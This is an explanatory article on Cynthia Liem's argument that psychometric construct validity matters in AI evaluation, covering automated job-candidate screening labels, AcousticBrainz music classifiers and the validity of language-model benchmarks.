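# Cynthia Liem on construct validity and psychometrics in AI evaluation

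## Liem's argument and the measurement terms it uses

Construct validity is an idea from psychological testing that some researchers now apply to artificial intelligence. A construct is an attribute that testers cannot observe directly, such as extraversion, musical mood or intelligence, so they infer it from indicators such as answers to a questionnaire. Construct validity is how well a score can be interpreted as reflecting the construct it is named after. Machine learning involves many scores named after constructs. Software rates the personality of job applicants and the mood of songs, and developers grade language models on "reasoning". The usual defence of these scores is accuracy on a test. Cynthia Liem, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, argues that high accuracy on a test does not show that a system measures what its makers say it measures.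 Liem proposes checking this with tools from psychometrics, the study of how well psychological instruments measure what their designers intend.

Liem is Associate Professor in Responsible and Trustworthy AI at Delft and a concert pianist, according to PublicSpaces' 2026 conference profile, *Cynthia Liem*. Liem's university staff page, also titled *Cynthia Liem*, lists two main research interests, one of which is the question "are we measuring and predicting what we intend to?" Andrew Demetriou, a frequent co-author, appears as a PhD student on an undated TU Delft staff list. Demetriou has a background in psychological research, including experiments on hormones and self-control in speed dating, according to TU Delft's publication list *A.M. Demetriou*.

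The two made the argument most fully in *Psychology Meets Machine Learning* (Liem, Langer and colleagues, 2018), a book chapter they wrote with five colleagues, most of them psychologists. The chapter uses automated job candidate screening as its case. Liem later examined music classifiers, and *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), which Liem co-wrote, examines claims of artificial general intelligence.

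### Inputs, functions and labels

In supervised learning, a system learns from examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input x, which is a list of numbers, with a label y. The practitioner picks a type of model, such as a neural network, and an error measure. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its outputs f(x) lie as close as possible to the labels. Since a model can memorise its training examples, the practitioner reports the error on a test set, a batch of examples that played no part in training. One common measure is the mean absolute error, which for n test examples is

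error = ( |f(x₁) − y₁| + … + |f(xₙ) − yₙ| ) / n

Every term in that sum is a distance from a label, so a system that reproduces bad labels perfectly has an error of zero. The training procedure cannot detect bad labels either, because, as Liem and colleagues explain, it handles only numbers and their statistical properties, and processes flower petal lengths and credit scores in the same way. Machine learning researchers often call the labels "ground truth", which suggests that the labels deserve trust.

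In many applications, someone can check a label against a fact, such as which digit a person wrote or whether a patient had the disease. Labels for mood or personality have no such fact behind them. For example, Liem said in an interview (ict-research.nl, *Reducing blind spots*, 2025) that a piece in a major key is not necessarily happy, yet many automatic classifiers learn from annotations suggesting that it is.

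The 2018 chapter mainly contrasts where psychologists and machine learning researchers put their effort. Psychologists scrutinise x and y. They want each input to be a validated measure with a meaning a person can state, and they want a theoretical reason to expect it to matter. For f(x), they seldom try anything other than linear regression, a weighted sum of the inputs. Machine learning researchers compare many kinds of model for f(x) and take y as given.

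Liem and colleagues illustrate this with two invented studies that both predict a human resources (HR) adviser's rating of a job candidate. In the psychologist's version, candidates take an IQ test and a personality questionnaire. The psychologist runs a linear regression on the scores and draws a conclusion about them, that conscientiousness predicts the adviser's rating while neuroticism makes no significant contribution. In the machine learning version, the input x is a 256-by-256-pixel portrait photo, which the researcher may first reduce to a count of the pixels in each of 128 brightness bands. The researcher trains a neural network to predict the rating and draws a conclusion about the network, that its mean absolute error on the test set is 0.3, against 0.4 for linear regression.

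The drop from 0.4 to 0.3 means the network's output is closer to the adviser's opinion. If the adviser favors certain faces, the better model reproduces that bias more closely. The psychologist's regression predicts the same rating, so it would have the same fault even with carefully chosen inputs. Personnel psychologists, however, openly debate whether ratings are good indicators of job performance. Machine learning practice is better in another respect, because it tests predictions on new cases. Liem and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists often say one variable "predicts" another when they collected both at about the same time.

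### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is and how free it is from random error. Internal consistency is how well the items within one test agree with each other. If ten questions are all about extraversion, people who agree strongly with one should tend to agree with the rest, and the statistic Cronbach's alpha summarises how far they do. Test-retest reliability is consistency over time. A personality questionnaire should give someone much the same score next month, but a mood questionnaire need not, since moods change.

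Inter-rater reliability is agreement between judges, and it matters most for machine learning because so many labels are human judgements. Demetriou, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Estimation of Values from Song Lyrics*, wanted labels for the personal values that lyrics express. They surveyed more than 500 people about 20 songs to estimate how many ratings each song would need. A later project on the same task, *Towards Automatic Personal Value Estimation in Song Lyrics with Large Language Models* (2025), put the number at about 15. With that many ratings, the average met the researchers' reliability thresholds, although individual raters still gave different scores. One or two annotators per song would have produced much noisier labels.

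Noise of this kind hides real relationships, and psychometrics can say by how much. Suppose that every observed score is a true score plus a random error, and that the errors are unrelated to one another and to everything else. Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. The errors add variation to both measures but nothing to what the measures have in common, so the correlation between them shrinks:

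observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the true correlation is .50, the predictor's reliability is .70 and the outcome's reliability is .80, the researcher will observe a correlation of about .50 × √(.70 × .80), or .37. The share of variation that the predictor accounts for drops from 25% to 14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs roughly 54 people instead of 29.

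The same arithmetic limits how strongly a model's predictions can correlate with the labels in a test set. If the labels have a reliability of .80, the predictions of a model that recovered every true score exactly would still correlate with them at only √.80, or about .89.

All this concerns random error. If every rater takes smiling candidates to be more competent, the raters will agree and reliability will be high, but the ratings will still partly measure smiling.

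### Validity

Validity is how well evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a score. It is a property of the interpretation rather than the test, so a vocabulary score may be a sound basis for conclusions about vocabulary but a poor one for conclusions about intelligence.

Criterion validity is how well a score correlates with an outcome of interest. In Liem and colleagues' example, applicants for a pilot's job fly a simulator during selection, and the test has criterion validity if their scores correlate with assessments of their flying after they are hired. Liem and colleagues concede that an employer can use this test without naming any construct, because a simulator session is a sample of the job. Someone who only wants to predict an outcome, and has good records of it, does not need much of Liem's argument. The argument applies once the score is given a name such as "conscientiousness",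 or once the outcome is itself someone's judgement of a construct.

The chapter illustrates construct validity with the Big Five, a questionnaire that describes personality along five dimensions. Researchers found similar numbers of dimensions in samples from different cultures, and found that the scores correlate with other meaningful variables. Such a case also includes convergent validity, which is evidence that two measures of the same construct agree. For example, different extraversion questionnaires should rank people similarly, and so should ratings by their relatives. Discriminant validity, which Liem and colleagues call "divergent validity", is evidence that a measure does not respond to things unrelated to its construct. An extraversion score that always rises and falls with conscientiousness may not measure a separate trait.

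In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl connected these checks through what they called the nomological network, the set of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observable behaviour. For extraversion, the network might include a strong link to friends' ratings, a moderate one to how much someone talks at a party, a weak one to conscientiousness and none to shoe size. A test gains construct validity as results match this pattern, including where the theory expects no relation. When a result does not match, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, so validation is slow and its conclusions are provisional.

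An ordinary machine learning evaluation checks only one link in such a network, the one between f(x) and y. For the photo model, further checks would include whether its output agrees with a second, independent rating of the same candidates and stays the same when someone brightens the photo.

The chapter seems to misuse the term "criterion validity" when it turns to machine learning. Liem and colleagues write that the field hardly ever questions criterion validity, which they explain as the alignment of y with what it is supposed to measure. But they earlier define it as the correlation between a score and an outcome, and machine learning researchers check something very similar every time they compare f(x) with y. Those researchers do not examine whether y measures what it is supposed to, which is closer to a question about the construct validity of the labels. Liem and colleagues probably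 had in mind what personnel psychologists call the criterion problem, the doubt whether a supervisor's rating captures job performance. Their complaint still holds with the correct term, but the term matters because a developer could otherwise answer the complaint by pointing to a high correlation with the labels.

### The diagnosis in 2025 and 2026

Much of the field has since moved from predicting labels to testing general-purpose language models on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers deal with construct validity. Their keyword search of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024, returned 2,189. A language model helped cut these to 522. Then 29 experts read them and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

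Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is the obvious way to look for convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers usually cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is more than chance.

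"Hardly ever questioned" is therefore too strong for this literature, since about half of the authors address the matter. The standard for evidence was low, though, since an argument that the tasks came from real programming work could count. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles to check the review's reliability. Their agreement was .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

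In GSM8K, one of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues discuss, the problem has moved from the labels to the name of the total score. The benchmark consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and the label y for each problem is a number that anyone can verify. But it is doubtful whether the total score should be called "multi-step mathematical reasoning" when a model may have seen similar problems in training. Convergent and discriminant checks apply to this case too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct and looks for it in the pattern of correlations between benchmarks. Scores on several mathematics tests should correlate with one another, and for reasons that set mathematics apart from other abilities.

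How much a developer has to prove depends on the claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) is a philosophical paper that also draws on psychological validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score by itself describes performance on one dataset and one task. Concluding that a model will do equally well on new data of the same kind requires enough test data, drawn at random from the same source and independent of the model. Conclusions about other datasets, or about an ability in general, need further assumptions, each supported by its own evidence.

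Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that drove progress in image recognition during the 2010s. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. By one estimate, a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label. The ranking still showed which methods were better, even though the absolute error rate was a poor guide to how well computers classify images in general. This counts against a sweeping version of Liem's argument. Engineers needed to know only which model was ahead, so they could make real progress with labels that nobody had properly validated.

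The claim that a language model can reason is a different kind of claim. To support it, Freiesleben and Zezulka require a theory of what reasoning is and how it relates to other constructs, along with test items that sample the behaviour the theory describes. This is close to what Cronbach and Meehl asked for in 1955. Psychologists have found such support hard to supply even for humans, and Freiesleben and Zezulka advise against giving language models tests designed for people as a substitute.

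## Judging job candidates from short videos

The 2018 chapter grew out of a project on big data in psychological assessment, which the European Commission funded from 2017 to 2019. Liem and Demetriou were discussing automated hiring with psychologists from Rotterdam and Saarbrücken, and they found that they had different ideas of a good solution. Liem and colleagues wrote the chapter as a tutorial for both fields. Its case study is a hiring system that Liem and co-author Achmadnoer Sukma Wicaksana had built for a public competition. In March 2019, Liem and Demetriou presented the work to psychologists at the symposium *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Assessment*, part of the International Convention of Psychological Science in Paris.

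### How the competition got its labels

ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine learning contests, held the competition in 2017 as its Job Candidate Screening Challenge. Entrants had to predict from a short video whether a viewer would invite the speaker to a job interview, and then explain the prediction in words. The organisers describe the data in *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018), which Liem co-wrote. They cut 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds from more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera in English. They used 6,000 clips for training, 2,000 for validation (so teams could check their progress) and 2,000 for the final test.

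About 2,500 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled the clips. They were asked to imagine being HR specialists and told that the candidates had already passed a competence check. For each comparison, a worker watched two clips and answered six questions. Five stood for the Big Five traits: which person was more friendly (extraversion), authentic (agreeableness), organised (conscientiousness), comfortable (low neuroticism) and imaginative (openness). The sixth asked which person the worker would rather invite to an interview. The organisers report 321,684 of these comparisons, or about 64 per clip.

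A comparison yields only a winner, but the entrants needed a number to predict. The organisers therefore fitted a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives every clip a strength s and assumes that

P(worker picks clip i over clip j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Two clips of equal strength each win half the time, and a clip that is stronger by 1 wins about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the workers' actual choices most probable. The organisers fitted the strengths separately for each question and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. One advantage is that workers do not have to agree on what seven out of ten for friendliness means. But the scores are only relative, so a score of 0.8 for extraversion means that a clip tended to beat other clips in this collection.

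No two workers judged the same pair, so the organisers could not calculate inter-rater agreement from the labels. Instead, they showed 100 of the pairs to 12 other people and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly divided. Entropy ranged from 0.72 for "organised" to 0.85 for "imaginative". With only two possible answers, those values would correspond to splits of about 80 to 20 and 72 to 28. Pooling 64 choices per clip averages out much of this disagreement, but it cannot remove a preference that most workers share.

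### What the accuracy scores mean

Liem and Wicaksana wanted a system that a hiring manager could follow. The improved version in the chapter measures facial movements, the pitch and energy of the voice, the number of words, and the difficulty of the language, a rough indicator of mental ability. Six linear regressions, one for each group of features, predict the interview score, and a seventh combines their predictions. The system can then report, for example, that a speaker used 47 words, which is at the 62nd percentile, and that a higher count usually raises the score. The winning team used thousands of features, some from neural networks.

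The challenge reported accuracy as 1 minus the mean absolute error. On the interview question, Liem and colleagues give 0.8950 for their improved system and 0.9198 for the winner. The winner's figure comes from the validation clips; on the test clips it scored 0.9209. They call the differences small in absolute terms and say the outcomes suggest that personality and interview scores "can be predicted with high accuracy".

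These figures look better than they are, because ignoring the videos and always guessing the average also scores high. Escalante and colleagues found that this scored 0.8817 on the interview question, better than the fourth-place team. If the labels followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, their average distance from the mean would be 0.15 × √(2/π), or about 0.12. Guessing the mean every time would then score about 1 − 0.12, or 0.88.

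| Interview prediction | Score | Error compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team, test clips | 0.9209 | 33% lower |
| Delft system, improved version | 0.8950 | 11% lower |
| Delft system, competition version | 0.8877 | 5% lower |
| Always guessing the average | 0.8817 | – |
| Fourth-placed team | 0.8721 | 8% higher |

By this comparison, the winner removed about three times as much error as the improved Delft system, so using the simple, explainable model reduced accuracy more than the chapter suggests. Escalante and colleagues also print an accuracy formula that would have made this clear, because it divides a system's error by the error of guessing the average. Under that formula, guessing the average would score about 0 and the winner about 0.33. But the published scores match the simpler formula in the chapter instead.

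Guessing the average is also useless for hiring, since it doesn't rank the candidates. When the organisers reduced the task to sorting clips into high and low interview scores, the best system was right 77% of the time, against about 50% for chance. Some of that success may come from recognising people. For 84% of the test clips, the training set contained another clip from the same YouTube video, often with a similar label. A fairer test would put all of a person's clips in either the training set or the test set.

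### What the labels measure

A perfect score would only mean that a system reproduced the labels, which Liem and colleagues doubt for several reasons. One is that the labels relied on a single question per trait. Personality questionnaires use many items because each trait has several sides. With one item, researchers cannot check internal consistency, and anything peculiar to the word "organised" directly affects the score for conscientiousness. Liem and colleagues accept that crowdworkers will not complete a full questionnaire for every clip, but they think a few items per trait would be feasible and that researchers should test whether this improves the labels.

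The wording is another problem. Liem and colleagues write that equating extraversion with "friendly (vs. reserved)" would not be logical to a psychologist, and that anyone who does so should defend it explicitly. A reserved person can be friendly, and many people would take friendliness as a sign of agreeableness.

The layout may have made the problem worse. Every question asked workers to choose between two people and put the favourable description on the left and the unfavourable one on the right. A worker in a hurry could pick the more likeable person six times. The usual remedy is to reverse some of the questions, but Liem and colleagues doubt this would work with people trying to finish quickly.

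Finally, after looking at the clips with the highest and lowest scores, they suggest that the labels may really be ratings of "youthful attractiveness". Later work partly supports this. In *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) returned to the workers' raw choices. They used software to estimate the attractiveness and age of white speakers, and compared only speakers of the same gender. Workers chose the more attractive person more often, a tendency that grew with the difference in attractiveness and was strongest between women. Workers also tended to prefer younger women, but on most questions they preferred older men. The results therefore support "attractive" for both genders but "youthful" only for women. The attractiveness estimates have their own validity problem, because the software was trained on the opinions of 60 volunteers aged 18 to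 27.

Interview scores also differed between groups. Escalante and colleagues found that 56% of women's clips scored above average, compared with 49.5% of men's, and that 54% of white speakers' clips did, compared with 44% of African-American speakers'. The correlations are only about .07, so gender and ethnicity each explain roughly half a percent of the variation in scores. Still, the winning system's predictions followed much the same pattern by age and gender as the labels.

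Turning choices into scores made the differences look larger. Jacques Junior and colleagues report that when workers compared a man with a woman, they chose the woman as more extraverted 55.3% of the time, but the woman had the higher final score in 61.6% of the same pairs. Part of this increase is probably a normal effect of averaging, because noise in individual choices pulls their percentages towards 50 and the scores contain less noise.

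In support of the labels, Escalante and colleagues report that the five trait scores together predict the interview score with an R² of 0.91, meaning they account for 91% of its variation. This would follow if workers judged personality and then chose whom to invite on that basis, since the instructions told them to treat competence as settled. It would also follow if workers picked the person they liked better on every question, because all six scores would then measure the same liking and any five would predict the sixth. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a general impression colours judgements of specific qualities. Because the same worker answered all six questions about a pair, even a passing whim would affect all six answers.

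Checking discriminant validity could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could measure how strongly the trait scores correlate with one another, or have one group of workers judge the traits and another choose whom to interview. The published results are mixed. Women scored higher than men on extraversion (a correlation of .21) but not on agreeableness (−.02), so the scores cannot all reflect the same general liking. But one analysis found that conscientiousness mattered most for an interview invitation, while the winning team's analysis, which used predicted traits, ranked agreeableness first. Such disagreements are common when predictors overlap heavily.

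The organisers can answer much of this criticism because they set out to predict "apparent" personality, the impression a speaker makes on strangers. They say that matching the speaker's true personality was not the central question. They hoped to learn what drives biased first impressions. That aim is reasonable, and crowdworkers' opinions are the right data for it. But it does not justify using the scores to screen applicants, and apparent friendliness is still only part of apparent extraversion.

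Strangers' impressions may also contain some real information. Liem and colleagues cite research in which people judged extraversion quite accurately from brief glimpses of behaviour. In other research they cite, observers' ratings of personality predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. Nobody knows whether the ChaLearn labels contain such information, because the organisers had no questionnaire results or job records to compare them with.

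### Combining the two fields' methods

Liem and colleagues describe four ways in which psychologists and machine learning researchers could combine their methods:

1. Keep the psychologist's inputs and outcome, such as test scores and a performance rating, but try other models besides linear regression.
2. Keep the usual machine learning set-up, but choose features for psychological reasons. The Delft system is an example.
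3. Train a model to reproduce the scores of an established instrument, for instance to estimate from a video how the speaker would score on a personality questionnaire. Psychologists could then use the estimate in place of the questionnaire.
4. Train a model to go directly from the raw video to the final outcome, with no steps in between that a person could interpret.

They expect psychologists to accept new regression models easily. They consider predicting the outcome directly from video the most controversial approach, because it gives psychologists no meaningful variables to examine.

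This ranking is mostly about how well people can understand the model, which is separate from how good the labels are. The Delft system used features that anyone could understand and still inherited every fault in the crowdworkers' answers. Only reproducing an established instrument necessarily replaces those answers with validated scores. Liem and colleagues warn that even then the model may learn some other pattern in the data, so it needs extensive validation of its own.

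Several of their recommendations concern the labels. They want employers to define good job performance before anyone builds a system to predict it, and to consider more than individual output, such as whether someone helps colleagues. They also want researchers to apply psychometric principles when designing labelling tasks, because the usual checks on crowdsourced labels test only reliability. They would use algorithms to support a human recruiter, mainly for a rough first selection from a large pool. The system should then be judged by whether it finds the strongest candidates rather than by its average error over all of them.

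### Whether prediction is enough

An employer might answer that none of this matters as long as the system picks people who turn out to be good at the job. Liem and colleagues accept this argument when the test is a sample of the job itself, such as the pilots' simulator test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general version, which distinguishes claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct.

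Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. This ability is a criterion, so a researcher can give the system those questions or show that Olympiad scores predict textbook scores. One could also claim that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, and this claim needs far more support, including evidence that the score agrees with other measures of reasoning and does not mainly reflect memorisation. They draw on the educational researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued that a test can be valid for predicting an outcome even if its construct is poorly defined.

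The ChaLearn results support some claims better than others. They give moderate support to the claim that a system can predict how crowdworkers will judge a new clip, which is what the challenge measured, with some doubt about how well the systems would do on people they had never seen. The claim that a system measures extraversion is about a construct, so all the objections to the labels apply. The employer's claim, that a system can pick people who will do well at work, is about a future outcome that the challenge did not measure. Supporting it would require records of how people performed after they were hired, and the speakers in these videos had not applied for a job.

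Real employers have such records, but these are often supervisors' ratings. Liem and colleagues imagine a supervisor who gives higher ratings to employees who chat about football. An algorithm that learns to predict these ratings will select football fans. Its predictions could be very accurate, and checking them against the same supervisor's ratings next year would not reveal the problem. Salaudeen and colleagues list this kind of fault as criterion contamination, where something irrelevant influences the outcome measure. They also list criterion deficiency, where the measure leaves out something relevant.

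A supervisor's rating is therefore a criterion in their sense, but job performance, which the rating is supposed to represent, is closer to a construct. An employer who says that only prediction matters has usually assumed, without noticing, that the rating has construct validity. Sales figures and customer satisfaction, which Liem and colleagues mention, depend less on one person's opinion. They can still be deficient, since an employee with excellent results may spoil the atmosphere in a team and do more harm than good. If a score predicted several such records about equally well for different groups of applicants, an employer would have a good case for using it without knowing what it measures.

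## Testing music classifiers without correct answers

In *Can't trust the feeling?*, Liem and Mostert (2020) examined a large collection of automatic music labels for which no correct answers existed, unlike the hiring competition, where every clip had a label, even if it was doubtful.

The collection was AcousticBrainz, a joint project of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and MusicBrainz, an open music database. Copyright prevents researchers from sharing commercial recordings, so volunteers ran the program Essentia on their own music files and uploaded only the resulting measurements. Ready-made classifiers turned these into scores for genre, mood and qualities such as danceability. Each score is the classifier's confidence in a label, from 0 to 1. Liem and Chris Mostert, also of Delft, analysed 1,805,912 entries.

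The classifiers had done well in the laboratory, where researchers tested them on songs from the same datasets as their training examples. But those datasets held only several hundred to several thousand songs, while the volunteers uploaded whatever they owned. Other researchers were already drawing conclusions from the results. MetaBrainz (2022), the foundation that runs MusicBrainz, reported on its blog that a team at the University of California, Irvine, had used AcousticBrainz data to argue that pop songs became less positive between 1985 and 2015.

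### Two borrowed ideas

Liem and Mostert took the idea of the nomological network from psychology. Two classifiers for jazz should give high scores to the same songs, and a song that scores high for "aggressive" should usually score low for "relaxed". Researchers can check these relationships without knowing the right label for any song.

The other idea, metamorphic testing, comes from software engineering. Testers often lack an "oracle", an independent way of knowing what a program should output. They can still change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, often none, and check whether it does. For example, a tester of a sine program may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x). If the program gives different results for 1.3 and π − 1.3, it has a bug, although the tester can't tell which result is wrong. Passing the test doesn't show that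 the program is correct, since a program that returned 0 for every input would also pass.

For music, the equivalent is a change that listeners would not notice or care about. For example, saving a jazz recording in another file format, such as MP3, doesn't change its genre.

### Classifiers for the same genre

AcousticBrainz used three genre classifiers, called Dortmund, Rosamerica and Tzanetakis, each trained on a different dataset. Several labels appear in all three, so Liem and Mostert could correlate their scores across the collection:

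| Label | Dortmund and Rosamerica | Dortmund and Tzanetakis | Rosamerica and Tzanetakis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | .22 | .08 | .02 |
| Rock | .24 | −.06 | −.07 |
| Pop | .11 | −.05 | .06 |

Even the highest of these correlations, .24, means two rock classifiers share only about 6% of their variation. The highest correlation for any shared genre was .29, for classical music. All the correlations are statistically significant, but with 1.8 million entries, even a correlation of .01 is significant.

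The mood classifiers did better. "Aggressive" and "not relaxed" correlated at .59, and "acoustic" and "not electronic" at .58. "Happy" and "not sad" correlated at only .13, which conflicts with a standard psychological model that puts happiness and sadness at opposite ends of one dimension. This result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than the genre results are, because plenty of music is neither happy nor sad. Such a song should score low on "happy" and high on "not sad", which lowers the correlation even if both classifiers work perfectly.

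Different label sets may also account for some of the disagreement between the genre classifiers. If one has a separate label for heavy metal and another does not, the first may label a song metal and the second may label it rock. That might explain a modest correlation for rock, but hardly a negative one.

### What disagreement can show

Low agreement shows that something is wrong without showing where. Suppose that every song has some true degree of jazziness. The correlations of classifiers A and B with this truth then limit how little A and B can correlate with each other:

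r(A, B) ≥ r(A, truth) × r(B, truth) − √(1 − r(A, truth)²) × √(1 − r(B, truth)²)

Two of the jazz classifiers correlated at .02, so they cannot both correlate with the truth above about .71. One could still be excellent, at .95, if the other is no better than about .33, but we can't tell from their correlation which one is better. High agreement would not have shown that they were accurate either, since two classifiers can make the same mistakes.

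Psychologists usually deal with this by comparing a new test with one that is already supported by good evidence. None of the three genre classifiers could serve as that standard. Liem and Mostert cite earlier work that tested several well-known genre classifiers against independent labels and found that they did not generalise well beyond their original datasets.

### Repeat submissions of one recording

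Volunteers often submitted the same recording more than once, from different files and with different versions of Essentia. Liem and Mostert used 941,018 submissions of 299,097 recordings as a metamorphic test, in which the scores for one recording should be nearly identical each time.

Liem and Mostert measured instability in two ways. For the pooled variance, they calculated how much the confidence scores for each recording varied around their average, then averaged the results across recordings, giving more weight to those with more submissions. For the entropy, they used the labels that each recording's submissions received. The ChaLearn organisers had also used entropy to measure disagreement.

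The two measures can disagree. If one submission of a song scores .49 for "female" and another scores .51, the variance is tiny but the label flips. The classifier for the singer's gender looked stable by variance but unstable by entropy, apparently because many of its scores were close to .5.

A classifier that labels every song "electronic" would be perfectly stable, just as the program returning 0 passes the sine test, so stability alone doesn't show that the labels are right. Liem and Mostert therefore also calculated the entropy of each classifier's labels over the entire collection. Low entropy means that a few labels dominate. The genre classifiers were stable but highly biased, and Dortmund wrongly labelled many entries as electronic. Low entropy alone would not prove an error, because volunteers might have uploaded mostly one kind of music.

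This bias may also explain some of the low correlations. If a classifier gives nearly every song the same score for jazz, its scores have little variation that could correlate with another classifier's scores.

### Scores bunched at odd values

When Liem and Mostert plotted the scores, they found sharp spikes at particular values. For example, 485,184 entries, or 27% of the collection, had a "relaxed" score between .805 and .815. The "acoustic" and "electronic" scores had similar spikes around .095 and .977, and the "sad" scores had a smaller one around .354.

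They compared the entries inside each spike with those outside all four using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if two groups have the same mix of, say, file formats and 1 if the mixes do not overlap at all. For the build of Essentia that produced the measurements, the distance was .70 for the "acoustic" spike, .69 for "electronic" and .62 for "relaxed". The distance reached .42 for bit rate, which reflects how heavily a file is compressed, and .34 for file format. It never exceeded .14 for genre, which they could check on 402,279 entries with labels from other sources. The spikes therefore seem to come from how volunteers processed the music rather than from its genre.

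The published counts also hint at a common cause. About 566,000 entries fell into at least one of the four spikes, but the spikes' sizes add up to about 1.32 million, so the average affected entry was in more than two of them. The "sad" spike fits less well. Its distance for software build was only .24, and it differed most in recording length, at .32.

### Weighing the explanations

Liem and Mostert consider whether the problem lies in the constructs themselves. Musicologists have long criticised genre as a concept, and sad music does not necessarily make people sad. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) cites a study in which people sorted songs into 19 genres and got between 26% and 71% of them right. If people apply the label "rock" differently, classifiers trained on different people's labels will too. This could explain much of the disagreement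 between genre classifiers, but not why a score would depend on a software build.

The new music may also have differed too much from the training data, which is plausible because the training sets were so small. Software interference best explains the spikes. The classifiers stayed the same throughout, so the software could only have affected their scores by changing the measurements they received. Earlier research had found that such measurements can change with the file format. An unusual software build may have produced values unlike any in the training data, and the classifiers may have responded with nearly the same score each time.

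The data cannot prove this, because nobody assigned builds or file formats to songs at random. A single volunteer with a huge collection of compressed files and an old version of Essentia could make build, format and bit rate all look important. In a controlled experiment, researchers would save the same recordings in several formats and run every copy through several builds, changing one thing at a time. They would need the audio, which AcousticBrainz never had.

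Sturm and Flexer ran a smaller experiment of this kind. They took 698 recordings of ballroom music in eight dance styles, such as waltz and tango, trained seven simple models on 488 of them to recognise the style, and tested the models on the other 210. The models were right 66% to 72% of the time, against about 12% for random guessing. This didn't show that they recognised rhythm, because competition rules prescribe a tempo for each dance, and the models could use tempo to identify the style. When Sturm and Flexer sped up or slowed down the test recordings without changing the pitch, accuracy fell sharply, which showed that the models relied heavily on tempo. The same models still scored 62% to 68% on a larger collection gathered from the same website a decade later. Doing well on new data therefore doesn't prove construct validity, because the new data may contain the same shortcut.

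Sturm and Flexer count Liem and Mostert's study among the relatively few in music research that deal with validity, and they treat low correlations between classifiers as a sign of construct validity problems. They draw a stricter conclusion than Liem and Mostert, arguing that a standard test-set result supports only the claim that a system "has learned something about this dataset". Broader claims may be true, but they need other evidence.

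### What became of AcousticBrainz

MetaBrainz stopped collecting data for AcousticBrainz in 2022. By then the project had 29.5 million submissions for 7.6 million recordings, according to its website. The team wrote in its closure announcement, *AcousticBrainz*, that the data was not good enough "to be useful for much at all". The genre models had worked poorly from early on, and attempts to build better ones had struggled with the full range of music. The team also lacked money and developers, and the stored measurements were too coarse for newer deep learning methods.

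The announcement does not mention Liem and Mostert, but it supports their doubts about the genre classifiers. It attributes less of the problem to the volunteers' files and software. When asked whether the submissions or the algorithms were at fault, a developer answered that the algorithms often got tempo and key wrong, and did so consistently across repeat submissions of a recording, which means a stability test would not catch those errors.

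Some users disagreed with the verdict. One DJ found the tempo and key data good enough for matching records. A member of the MetaBrainz team, answering a different user, wrote that a recommendation system needs more than 90% accuracy, and that some of the data might reach only 50% or 70%. The DJ and the team could both be right, since they wanted the data for different purposes.

### Measuring values in song lyrics

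Liem has also worked with Demetriou on building well-founded labels before training a model on them. A forerunner of this work, *Butter Lyrics Over Hominy Grit* (Kim, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020), scored lyrics by how close their words were to lists of words for personality traits and values. Lyrics features had a small but statistically significant effect on tasks such as genre classification. This showed that the features had some practical use, but not that the scores matched the values people perceive in a song.

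Demetriou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics*, therefore relied on people's judgments. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's established theory of ten personal values, such as power, hedonism and tradition. They chose 360 songs to cover different periods, genres, topics and popularity levels. About 600 people, representative of the US population by sex, age and ethnicity, each read 17 excerpts and rated how important every value was to the song's speaker, from −100 to +100. Each song received a median of 27 ratings.

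The questionnaire had only one item per value, a weakness Liem had criticised in the hiring labels. But earlier research had shown that these items correlate at .45 to .70 with longer questionnaires. People in that research were describing themselves, so it only indirectly supports using the items on lyrics.

The reliability of the average ratings exceeded .9 for all ten values, but individual raters may not have agreed closely. By the standard formula for averaging, the average of 27 raters reaches .9 even if a single rater's reliability is only .25. When Demetriou and colleagues tested whether raters put the values in a consistent order, 62 songs had no value with a clear position and another 96 had only one. They treated the unclear values as tied, which kept this uncertainty in the data, whereas a typical labelling project would have forced an answer.

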